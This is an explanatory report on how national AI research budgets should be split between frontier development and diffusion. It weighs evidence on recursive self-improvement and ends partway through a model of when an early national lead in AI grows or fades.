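# Rapid or gradual AI progress: what each means for national research investment

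## What is the choice between frontier investment and diffusion?

Governments that want their countries to benefit from artificial intelligence can fund two broad kinds of work. Frontier investment pays for building the most capable general AI systems, which takes specialised chips, large data centres, a lot of electricity and a small pool of expert researchers. Diffusion investment pays for putting AI to use in firms, hospitals, government offices, households and the armed forces, at home or abroad. Most governments do some of both, but the two draw on the same budgets, engineers and power supply, and a country that commits heavily to one cannot switch quickly to the other.

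*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), co-written by former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan, argues that how to divide money between frontier AI and diffusion depends on how AI develops. It says that people who put the frontier first assume that breakthroughs will compound and that rivals will struggle to copy them, while people who would rather spread American systems abroad often assume the opposite. Either group could waste the money, and perhaps the country's lead, if its assumption is wrong.

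### The terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general systems at a given time and the work of building them. One example from 2026 is Mythos, the most advanced model from the American developer Anthropic. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that the company opened Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. A model leaves the frontier when a better one appears, so a country that pays for a place there has to keep paying.

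One simple measure of diffusion is the share of people who use AI in their jobs. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Anthropic, 2025) put this share at 40% of American employees, up from 20% in 2023, with use concentrated in a few regions and a few kinds of task. The figure does not show how much their work has changed. According to older management research reviewed in *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a superior technology in an unprepared organisation does worse than an inferior one in an organisation that is ready for it. Diffusion therefore costs money even when the model is cheap, because someone has to reorganise the work around it.

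Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the research that produces better AI. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it described the model as "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself". The remark appears in Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the American research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the human researchers directed, checked and revised it. Sarma and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research. Neither definition requires a program to rewrite its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a feedback process that can run through AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and adds that AI doing a growing share of the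 work does not by itself show that such a process has taken hold.

Self-sustaining acceleration is a narrower event than recursive self-improvement, and it matters more for budgets. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines it as the point at which AI systems are enough to keep progress speeding up without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs, and notes that people often confuse the two. Suppose a laboratory's models write most of its code, but its progress still depends on buying twice as many chips every year. That laboratory has recursive self-improvement without self-sustaining acceleration, and its government still faces the problem of chip and electricity supply.

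The alternative is what Sullivan and Feldman call "bounded and jagged" progress. AI would run into limits, at least for a while, and systems would be superb at mathematics or coding but struggle with judgement, creativity or some physical work. Sarma and colleagues cite a field experiment at Boston Consulting Group in which consultants using GPT-4, a model from 2023, completed more tasks at higher quality when the tasks were within the model's range, and did substantially worse on tasks outside it. The range of tasks that models handle well has grown a lot since GPT-4, but people dispute whether some tasks will remain outside it.

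### Pace, ceiling and spread

Arguments about AI policy tend to conflate three variables: how fast capability grows (pace), the level at which growth stops or stalls for a long time (the ceiling), and how fast an existing capability spreads into use (diffusion). Rapid improvement in models does not by itself mean that machines will soon surpass people at everything, or that the economy is about to be transformed.

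A government cannot infer from the current speed of AI progress how capable AI will eventually become. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models capability growth as the result of two opposing effects. Better AI makes AI research more productive, but each further advance is harder to achieve. In this model, progress can be rapid without amplifying itself because research was already productive. Self-amplification can also start before anyone sees an acceleration, and growing difficulty can end it later. Sarma and colleagues describe a school of thought that expects a decade or more to pass between AI that fully automates research and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people in nearly every intellectual task. On that view, the bottlenecks are hardware, data or theoretical insight, and automated researchers would be of limited help with them.

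Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates for any capability: when a system first has it, when widely used products and workflows include it, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. They imagine a computer scientist who predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. AGI here means AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Both forecasters could be right, because one is predicting when AGI will exist and the other when it will have a major effect on labour.

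It is hard to tell from history how far apart the dates will fall. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Economists treat electricity as the standard case of a general-purpose technology, one that changes many industries once they reorganise around it, whereas signing up for a chatbot requires no reorganisation. Still, some advocates of the fast view expect very capable systems to solve their own deployment problems. If they are right, electricity would be a misleading precedent.

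Two mixed cases from the same review show why the distinction matters to a treasury. In the first, capability grows fast but diffusion is slow. The economy shows little effect, and outsiders cannot easily see what the newest systems can do. A government that waited for productivity statistics would act late. In the second, capability grows gradually but diffusion is fast. Firms quickly adopt modest improvements, and the economy changes a great deal without a jump in the technology. A government that watched only the leading models could easily spend too little on adoption. Researchers disagree on how likely such mixtures are. Those who expect gradual gains generally think capability and use will grow together, while those who expect a rapid takeoff think one could grow much faster than the other.

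### What a nation invests when firms do most of the spending

American public money led the way in nuclear physics, space and the early internet, but private firms are driving AI, as Segal points out in *The AI Balance of Power*. American private investment in AI is many times larger than federal non-defence research spending on it, and the US government does not own the leading laboratories or decide what they build. "National investment" therefore has to include not only research budgets but also taxes the state forgoes, purchases it makes and rules that steer private capital. It also includes the land, water and energy that governments now set aside for AI, a practice that Mint's *What's wrong with calling it an 'AI race'?* criticises.

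Some of this support never appears in public accounts. Sullivan and Feldman treat export controls on advanced chips as an implicit subsidy because the controls hold back American firms' strongest competitors and make American firms more valuable. Official statements also act as support, since investors expect favourable rules and take larger risks when senior officials call AI leadership a national priority. The effect may exceed that of a slow appropriation by Congress.

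Most of the tools can serve either frontier investment or diffusion, and the table lists the main ones. Its contrasts on power, immigration and education draw on *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025), an essay on American strategy. Several of the other entries are illustrations.

| Lever | Turned towards the frontier | Turned towards diffusion |
|---|---|---|
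| Research grants | New approaches to building AI | Ways to apply existing models in, say, medicine |
| Public compute (chips and data centres at state expense) | Capacity for large training runs | Capacity for universities, small firms and public services to run existing models |
| Tax credits | Relief for developers' research | Relief for firms that buy AI and retrain staff |
| Procurement | Early contracts for the newest models | Proven systems for everyday public services |
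| Permits and power | Very large training sites, with electricity from any source that is quick to build | Smaller data centres near users, with more solar power, batteries and grid |
| Export controls | Strict limits on rivals' access to chips | Terms that let partners buy and run the country's systems |
| Immigration | Immediate visas for elite researchers | Broader supply of skilled people from partner countries |
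| Training | Advanced study for future AI researchers | Science and technology education on a large scale |

The state can also intervene without spending anything. In June 2026 the US government revoked foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version of Mythos, and barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. Winter-Levy and colleagues report that it later lifted both restrictions. For a few weeks, the government decided who could use frontier models that private companies had paid for.

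Private spending also complicates the choice. Sullivan and Feldman observe that many leading American laboratories are betting on superintelligence and prioritizing enormous training runs over broad diffusion. One could infer that public money should go to adoption instead. A defender of frontier spending can reply that the firms' plans depend on things only the state can provide, such as permits, visas and protection against theft, and that some firms would otherwise build abroad, where energy is cheaper and rules are looser. It is useful to judge any item of public spending by what it adds to what private firms would have done anyway.

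### Who holds which view

Webster sorts the American debate into three camps. The first, the sprinters, believe that AGI, which he defines as human-level intelligence, is imminent, and that the first country to get it will enjoy self-reinforcing gains and a probably permanent advantage. He includes the technology executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, and some national security specialists such as Ben Buchanan. He finds few sprinters in China, though the developer DeepSeek is an important exception. Sprinters would spend on training sites and the power to run them, and Webster thinks this could mean cutting back or scrapping a new fighter aircraft or attack submarine. If AGI did not arrive, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars while China consolidated its industrial position.

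Marathoners expect significant but incremental change, one sector at a time. Webster considers this the dominant view among experts in both countries. Marathoners care more about running finished models for users (inference) than about training new ones. They would spend on adoption, cost control, batteries, the grid and long-term partnerships with other countries.

The skeptics, including Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and Gary Marcus, think AGI is decades away if it comes at all. They fear stranded data centres and a financial bubble, and would fund AI only where the benefit is beyond dispute, leaving more money for ships and long-range weapons. Webster argues that if they are wrong, the country would have to accept Chinese dominance or spend more to catch up than either of the other camps would have spent.

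Webster recommends the marathon for now because a government can scale that approach up or down. Part of his case, written in August 2025, is that AGI looked unlikely in the near term, so his recommendation has held up less well than his description of the camps. But that description ranks people from most to least excited about AI, which confuses the pace of AI progress with the spread of its use. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor mainly for the argument that economic change will be slow, and they point out that a person can hold that view while expecting the technology to advance quickly.

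Two further positions, on diffusion abroad and on restraint, fit poorly on Webster's scale. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, argues that Washington is racing China to the frontier and missing a second race over whose models African developers adopt, which they choose based on affordability, access and agency. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects outright the argument that America cannot slow down because China would not. Sullivan and Feldman consider a mutual limit on development plausible in the most dangerous kind of race but fragile, because each side would distrust the other, struggle to verify compliance and stand to gain by cheating.

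### The claim to test

The basic argument is that a nation's research spending should depend on how AI progresses. If progress is rapid and begins to sustain its own acceleration within years, even a narrow lead could prove decisive, so a nation should concentrate its resources at the frontier. If progress is gradual, and AI keeps improving but stays bounded and uneven, a nation should give priority to diffusion. Sullivan and Feldman reason this way, although they combine this question with two others to produce eight scenarios. Sullivan said on PBS that the superintelligence scenario would make computing power, talent and electricity especially important, along with safety and talks with China, so concentration in his sense involves more than buying chips.

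Each half of the claim depends on further assumptions. Mint's columnist argues that an early lead is decisive only if the gains from AI building AI are disproportionate, compound faster than they spread to others, and escape diminishing returns. Diffusion deserves priority only if a model some way behind the best is good enough for most purposes. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Who'll Win AI Race?*, the economist Jason Furman raises that possibility but leaves the question open. He compares the leading laboratories to makers of ever faster cars. A top speed of 500 miles an hour would matter only to racing drivers, and the best AI models might likewise matter only for cybersecurity and some cutting-edge research.

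Winter-Levy and colleagues distinguish the speed of progress from the "frontier premium", which is how far the leading models outperform cheap substitutes such as open-source models. Rapid progress with a large premium supports the case for concentrating investment at the frontier. If progress is just as rapid but cheap substitutes stay close behind, a country could pay for a breakthrough that others put to use first.

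## Is AI progress becoming self-sustaining, or is it bounded and uneven?

The case for concentrating money at the frontier depends on self-sustaining acceleration in AI progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a September 2026 paper by Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors, identifies the conditions this would require. Cunningham works at METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models and has produced some of the newest evidence on the question.

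### The condition

The model starts from algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a better method lets a developer reach the same level of capability with half the training compute. By one measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Past progress in algorithms gives researchers methods to build on, but it also makes new progress harder because the easiest ideas have already been found. It also helps indirectly, because better algorithms make AI models more capable, and more capable models help to find better algorithms.

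Economists measure links like these with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another while everything else stays fixed. The strength of the AI loop is the product of two elasticities, because the effect has to pass through both steps. Progress in algorithms sustains its own acceleration when

direct effect + (response of discovery to capability × response of capability to algorithms) > 1

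Suppose, using invented numbers, that algorithms become 1% more efficient. If the direct elasticity is 0.4, the flow of new improvements rises by 0.4%. If capability responds to algorithms with an elasticity of 0.8, and discovery responds to capability with an elasticity of 0.5, the AI loop adds another 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4%. The flow of improvements has then grown by 0.8%, less than the 1% growth in efficiency, so the growth rate falls and the acceleration fades. If the models become better researchers and the 0.5 rises to 0.8, the flow grows by 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 1.04%, and each round of progress speeds up the next.

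In this model, progress can fade even when research is fully automated, if new ideas become hard enough to find. An intelligence explosion is therefore not certain, contrary to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

### Where the 15% and the 9% come from

Nobody has measured the AI loop directly, so Cunningham's group worked backwards and asked how strong it would have to be. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many tests. The unknown is how much one more point raises AI research productivity.

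Existing estimates suggest that algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both roughly tripled each year, so the paper assumes that extra research effort produces a proportional gain in efficiency. Estimates from past models also link a 2.7-fold increase in training compute to about 6.5 more points on the index. The paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute, so a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency also adds 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must in turn raise research effort 2.7-fold, or roughly 15% per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 are one point apart, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

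The 9% is an estimate of how much each point has raised engineers' productivity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025 alongside Anthropic's first coding agent, and studies from that time did not establish that AI made engineers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

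Both figures are uncertain. According to the paper, the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and labour is only one input to research. Technical workers in METR's own survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With those gains, the same calculation gives only 2% to 4% per point. The 9%, however, is an average since early 2025, so it would hide a recent rise, and the paper reports ample evidence of one.

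The threshold could also change. Published estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold, depending on the method, the size of the models and how much of the training process they cover. At tenfold, with every other input unchanged, the threshold would drop to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold instead, because each unit of effort would then produce less progress. OpenAI has reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew a hundredfold in six months. The paper's conclusion that the loop is strengthening but not yet strong enough is a reasonable best guess, though a different value for a single input could reverse it.

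### What could hold the loop back

An elasticity that is high today can fall when another input becomes scarce, most obviously human researchers. If AI agents can write code and run experiments but cannot judge which experiments are worth the time, each additional agent helps less than the last while the number of good researchers stays the same.

Experimental compute may run short sooner. One estimate is that OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments. Automated researchers would have many more ideas to test and would need chips to test them. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, two of the paper's co-authors, had earlier tried to estimate how far cheap research labour can make up for scarce compute, but their results were inconclusive. This may be the most important unknown for a government, since public policy has more influence over chips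 and power than over research taste.

Training compute could also limit automated AI research. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms have improved by about 2.5 times a year for frontier models but only 1.5 times for small ones. If many new methods help only in very large training runs, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms and still have to wait for the data centres needed to use them. However, developers may have found methods suited to large runs because they were planning large runs, and might have found others if compute had been scarce.

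Researchers also disagree about the role of data. Some argue that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better data. Cleaning up web text gives a one-time boost, but AI systems may be able to help produce the specialised material that developers use later in training. Others find that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same amount of data, which would make data less likely to limit progress.

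Money relieves some of these shortages. Better AI models earn revenue, which buys more chips and data. This creates another feedback loop, slower than the others. Because it depends on the outside world, people can interrupt it. For example, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Progress can also speed up only temporarily if AI helps with some tasks more than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that training a model involves two steps of equal cost and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times cheaper would cut the total cost by 45%. Making it free would cut the total by 50%, and costs would then stop falling until someone improved the other step.

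Even a loop that keeps running might not change much outside the laboratory. The paper separates narrow capability, which is skill at improving algorithms, from broad capability, which is skill at work the wider economy pays for. Only narrow capability feeds the loop. Progress could therefore accelerate wherever a computer can check the answer, as in software and mathematics, while AI continued to improve at its old pace on messier work. The paper considers a narrow acceleration more likely than a broad one in the near term, though a narrow system might discover something widely useful, such as a way for models to learn from very few examples. Under a narrow acceleration, progress would be rapid in some fields and gradual in others, so neither label would describe it as a whole.

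### The evidence from inside the laboratories

In its August 2026 risk report, summarised in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would otherwise be. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research, up from under 1% in February. That figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

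METR's findings of 5 November drew on 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's data on training, compute and unreleased models, and on interviews with about 15 employees. According to the report, which thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, although it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR also concluded that Anthropic's public report in August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

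METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration and ruled out faster growth in training compute. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR did not think they could explain how long it had lasted, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Employees described AI mostly as an assistant, though there were some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

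Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision, writing that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Salvaggio points out that Anthropic was about to go public at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion, and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors (*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). METR takes no payment from the companies, though they give it access to their models.

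The measurements have limits. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The most dramatic figure, which is also the weakest, comes from staff who used the best internal model. They rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR gave these informal polls very little weight. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May for its sample size, its framing and the coarseness of its questions.

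Even a true doubling of pace would not meet the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, which concerns what would happen if Anthropic stopped adding compute. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic was still adding it. 80,000 Hours describes a trend line that became about twice as steep around October 2025. A large one-off boost from AI assistance would produce a single bend like that, whereas a self-sustaining process would keep making the line steeper. One year of scores from one company is too little to tell the two patterns apart. METR thinks AI's contribution has grown over time. It saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the review.

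虎嗅网's *递归自我改进（RSI）科普综述* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, discusses an internal OpenAI index of how well models can take part in AI research, for example by debugging research systems or tuning training recipes. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9%, up from 41.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. OpenAI has not released the full set of questions, the weights or the formula, so the score does not mean that self-improvement is 57.9% complete. OpenAI also says it has built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction.

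Google's evidence consists mainly of executives' remarks. *2027*, a personal blog by therandomarchivist, quotes co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". The blog also reports that OpenAI gave a new model a "High" rating for self-improvement in November. Neither report includes a measurement that could be compared with METR's.

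### Tests from outside

There is little evidence of the most direct sign that AI progress is self-sustaining, which would be an improved system that is better than its predecessor at making the next improvement. 虎嗅网 describes AIDE², a research agent that ran unattended for eight days and produced seven successive improved versions, with gains that carried over to unfamiliar tasks. Nobody has shown that the later versions were better at improving another system. Wen's survey of published research, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), found that some systems improve the way they generate updates, but only in limited settings. The studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement. However, published work lags behind what the laboratories run internally, and *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes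 that nobody systematically reports how far AI developers have automated their research. It adds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda.

R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes a mid-2026 test of that kind of judgement by Kirgis and colleagues. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished research papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, additional computing credits and open access to the web. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both of which meant rejection.

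The agents read the literature, set up the machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They did badly at choosing which hypotheses to pursue and at abandoning dead ends. Their own automated reviews identified many of the flaws that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly carried on regardless. Neither spent even half its budget. The sample is only two papers, and the graders had their own answers to the same questions. AI judgement looked better in Anthropic's internal tests. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. Choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than running a whole project, which may explain much of the difference.

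METR's time horizons show a similar gap between what models can sometimes do and what they do dependably. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported in December 2025 that Opus 4.5's horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% reliability but 27 minutes at 80%. Horizons have risen quickly since then. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Mythos Preview's horizon at 50% reliability at 16 hours or more, about the longest that METR's tasks can measure.

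Reliability matters because research consists of many steps in sequence. If each of ten steps succeeds 80% of the time and nobody catches the errors, the whole sequence succeeds about one time in ten. At 50% per step, it succeeds about one time in a thousand. Automatic checks can improve these odds by catching errors along the way, which is one reason to expect the fastest progress in fields where results are easy to check.

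The time horizons also come almost entirely from software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks with clear success criteria. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when automatic tests score it. The trend in time horizons is therefore good evidence that narrow capability is growing fast, but much weaker evidence about broad capability.

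### Why the forecasts are so far apart

The forecasts below are not all predictions of the same event.

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | Median 2047 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Experts and superforecasters, August 2025 | Growth in effective compute (compute and algorithms combined) triples in pace by 2029 | 20% and 8% | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* |
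| Jack Clark, Anthropic co-founder, May 2026 | AI that could build its own successor by the end of 2028 | 60% | *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* |
| OpenAI's target | An AI model that can do AI research | March 2028 | The Indian Express |
| Benjamin Todd, November 2026 | Near-full automation of Anthropic's research | Plausible by the end of 2027 | thezvi |

Different definitions explain part of the spread. The two medians from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, even though the same researchers gave both, because full automation of labour also requires adoption. Sarma and colleagues also found that changing a question's wording can move the answers by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

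Timing explains more of it. The survey predates coding agents, and researchers' expectations were already changing quickly. Its median date for machines outperforming people was 13 years earlier than the previous year's. METR's report then shifted opinion again. thezvi notes that the forecaster Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. thezvi also places the measured pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of very rapid progress.

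The forecasters also treat trends differently. Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures for AI-led research, which assumes the remaining tasks will be about as easy to automate as the earlier ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, calculates that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth partly to developers putting more compute into reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), and expects growth to slow once that method takes a sizeable share of spending. Its median estimate still puts AGI about three years away.

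People inside the laboratories have seen evidence that outsiders have not, but they also have commercial reasons to expect success. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive, so access to information does not settle the matter.

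## When does an early lead grow, and when does it fade?

If AI begins to sustain its own acceleration, the country that gets there first will be ahead. Countries that led in earlier technologies usually lost their lead as rivals copied the technology and invested in it. The case for concentrating money at the frontier depends on a lead in AI lasting longer. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Tobias Sytsma (2026) built a mathematical model to work out when it would.

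A decisive economic advantage is a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can no longer catch up. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking matters more than its size. A country with twice its rival's income does not have a decisive advantage if the gap narrows every year, but a country only slightly ahead may have one if the gap keeps widening.

The term adapts "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 as superiority in technology and other respects sufficient for "complete world domination". People usually picture this in military or political terms, as the result of a jump in capability that rivals cannot answer. Sytsma's concept concerns only income, and leaves open whether a country so far ahead could or would coerce the others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay that its author calls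 speculative, connects the two ideas. It suggests that a country producing more than 99% of the world's output could gain Bostrom's kind of advantage without attacking anyone or breaking international norms.

### The gaps between leader and follower

Sytsma's model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in three areas. AI quality (x) is how effectively a country's AI raises productivity. Deployment, or diffusion (z), is how widely the country uses that AI. Hardware (h) is the capacity to run it, including chips, data centres and energy. Each gap, written Δ, is the leader's level minus the follower's on a logarithmic scale. A gap of 0 means the two countries are level, 0.5 means the leader is about 65% ahead, and 4.6 means the leader's level is about 100 times the follower's.

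The leader begins with a head start of between three months and two years, during which it gets an extra push on all three gaps. After that push has died away, the gaps change each year as follows:

change in Δx = λx Δx + β × (Δz or Δh, whichever is smaller)

change in Δz = ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × (the excess of Δz over Δh, if any)

change in Δh = μ Δy + λh Δh

The λ (lambda) terms are the rates at which each gap grows or shrinks on its own. If λx is −0.25, the quality gap halves in just under three years as the follower copies the leader's methods. If λx is positive, the gap widens.

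The other letters describe how the gaps affect each other. β is how much AI improves through use, ρ is how strongly improvements in AI encourage wider use, and μ is how strongly a lead in income (Δy) turns into a lead in hardware. τ is a brake that applies when the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run.

Suppose the quality and deployment gaps are both 0.5, hardware is plentiful, λx is −0.2 and β is 0.9. Copying then narrows the quality gap by 0.1 a year, and learning from use widens it by 0.45. The quality gap therefore grows by 0.35 a year, even though the follower is copying quickly.

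Income depends on both quality and deployment. When investment moves quickly to the most productive uses, the income gap is Δx + Δz, or Δx + Δh if hardware is scarce. Slow investment delays the income gap, but when hardware is plentiful, it cannot stop a lead that is already reinforcing itself.

### Three routes to a lasting lead

The most familiar way for an early lead to grow is self-improvement, which in this model means λx is above 0. The leader uses its better AI to build still better AI, and gains more from this than the follower gains from copying. Within the ranges Sytsma considers, no other force in the model can then close the gap.

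Whether λx is positive depends on how much of the leader's progress leaks to the follower, as well as on whether acceleration is self-sustaining. Progress could therefore keep accelerating in both countries while the gap between them shrank. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* illustrates the effect of secrecy with scenarios in which closed laboratories drift apart as small differences in their internal gains accumulate, while laboratories that exchange methods share the gains.

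A lead can also grow without any self-improvement. In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, wide use teaches developers how to improve their AI, and the improved AI attracts more use. With plentiful hardware, the lead grows if

βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the forces that erode the lead. A deployment gap of 1 adds β to the quality gap each year, while copying shrinks the quality gap at the rate λx, so it can sustain a quality gap of size β/λx. Each unit of quality gap can in turn sustain a deployment gap of ρ/λz. If the product of these two ratios is more than 1, the deployment gap grows with each pass through the loop.

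When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot deploy more AI than its machines can run, and the flywheel stalls. The lead can still grow if the leader puts enough of its extra income into hardware:

βμ > λx(λh + μ)

Here income buys hardware, hardware permits more use, use improves the AI, and better AI raises income. The μ on the right appears because extra hardware also brings in income that helps pay for its replacement, so the hardware gap erodes at the slower rate λh + μ. Sytsma calls the result a hardware moat. A shortage that slows the leader at first can later protect it, because the follower has less income to spend on scarce hardware.

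### Four worked cases

Sytsma illustrates these conditions with several invented cases, each with a six-month head start and fast-moving investment. The table applies both tests to four of them.

| Case | If hardware is plentiful: βρ and λxλz | If hardware is scarce: βμ and λx(λh + μ) | The lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, below 0.0625 | 0.0005, below 0.06 | Fades |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, above 0.0225 | 0.01, below 0.015 | Stays bounded |
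| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, above 0.04 | 0.09, above 0.02 | Grows |
| Intelligence explosion | λx is 0.1, so the test is met | λx is 0.1, so the test is met | Grows |

In the scaling wall scenario, AI progress runs into limits. Every gap halves in less than three years, developers learn little from the use of their systems, and the countries return to parity.

In the development flywheel, the gaps would also fade quickly on their own, and AI is no more productive than a human worker. The lead still grows because quality and deployment strongly reinforce each other. With plentiful hardware, the logarithmic gap would double about once a year, so a leader 65% ahead would be 172% ahead about a year later. Deployment would soon need more hardware than was available, and the lead would then keep growing more slowly, with the logarithmic gap doubling about every four and a half years.

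The stable gap is the most awkward case for a government. Hardware is scarce in this case, and 0.01 is below 0.015, so the lead shrinks, but very slowly. With Sytsma's numbers, it halves about every 32 years, which would look permanent to anyone watching for a decade or two. More chips could also turn this fading lead into a growing one, because the shortage keeps it bounded. With plentiful hardware, 0.08 is well above 0.0225 and the lead would grow.

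### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, following each run for 20 years. He counted a run as extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year for 20 years to reach that gap. If it then spent 10% of its income on AI hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's annual output each year.

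About a fifth of the runs converged, meaning that the lead faded. About half reached the 100-fold gap. In the remaining 28% or so, the lead grew so slowly that after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer. It would therefore be misleading to say that four-fifths of the runs ended in dominance.

A longer head start made the lead larger but did not determine whether it grew or faded. With fast-moving investment, extending the head start from three months to two years raised the share of runs with a 100-fold gap from 46% to 62%, while the share that converged barely changed. This is because neither mathematical condition for a growing lead includes the size of the head start. A government that pays for an extra year's head start would get a much larger lead if the feedback is already strong enough for leads to grow. Otherwise, the gain would be temporary.

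Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96% included self-improvement. Of the other 82 runs, 80 reached it because of the hardware moat and 2 because of the flywheel alone. With Sytsma's ranges, the flywheel condition holds in roughly six out of seven draws without self-improvement. But growing deployment usually runs into a hardware shortage, and from then on the lead depends on reinvestment.

The lead also grew faster with self-improvement. In an online summary of the research, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years to reach the 100-fold gap with self-improvement and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improvement took as little as three years.

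### What the follower can do about it

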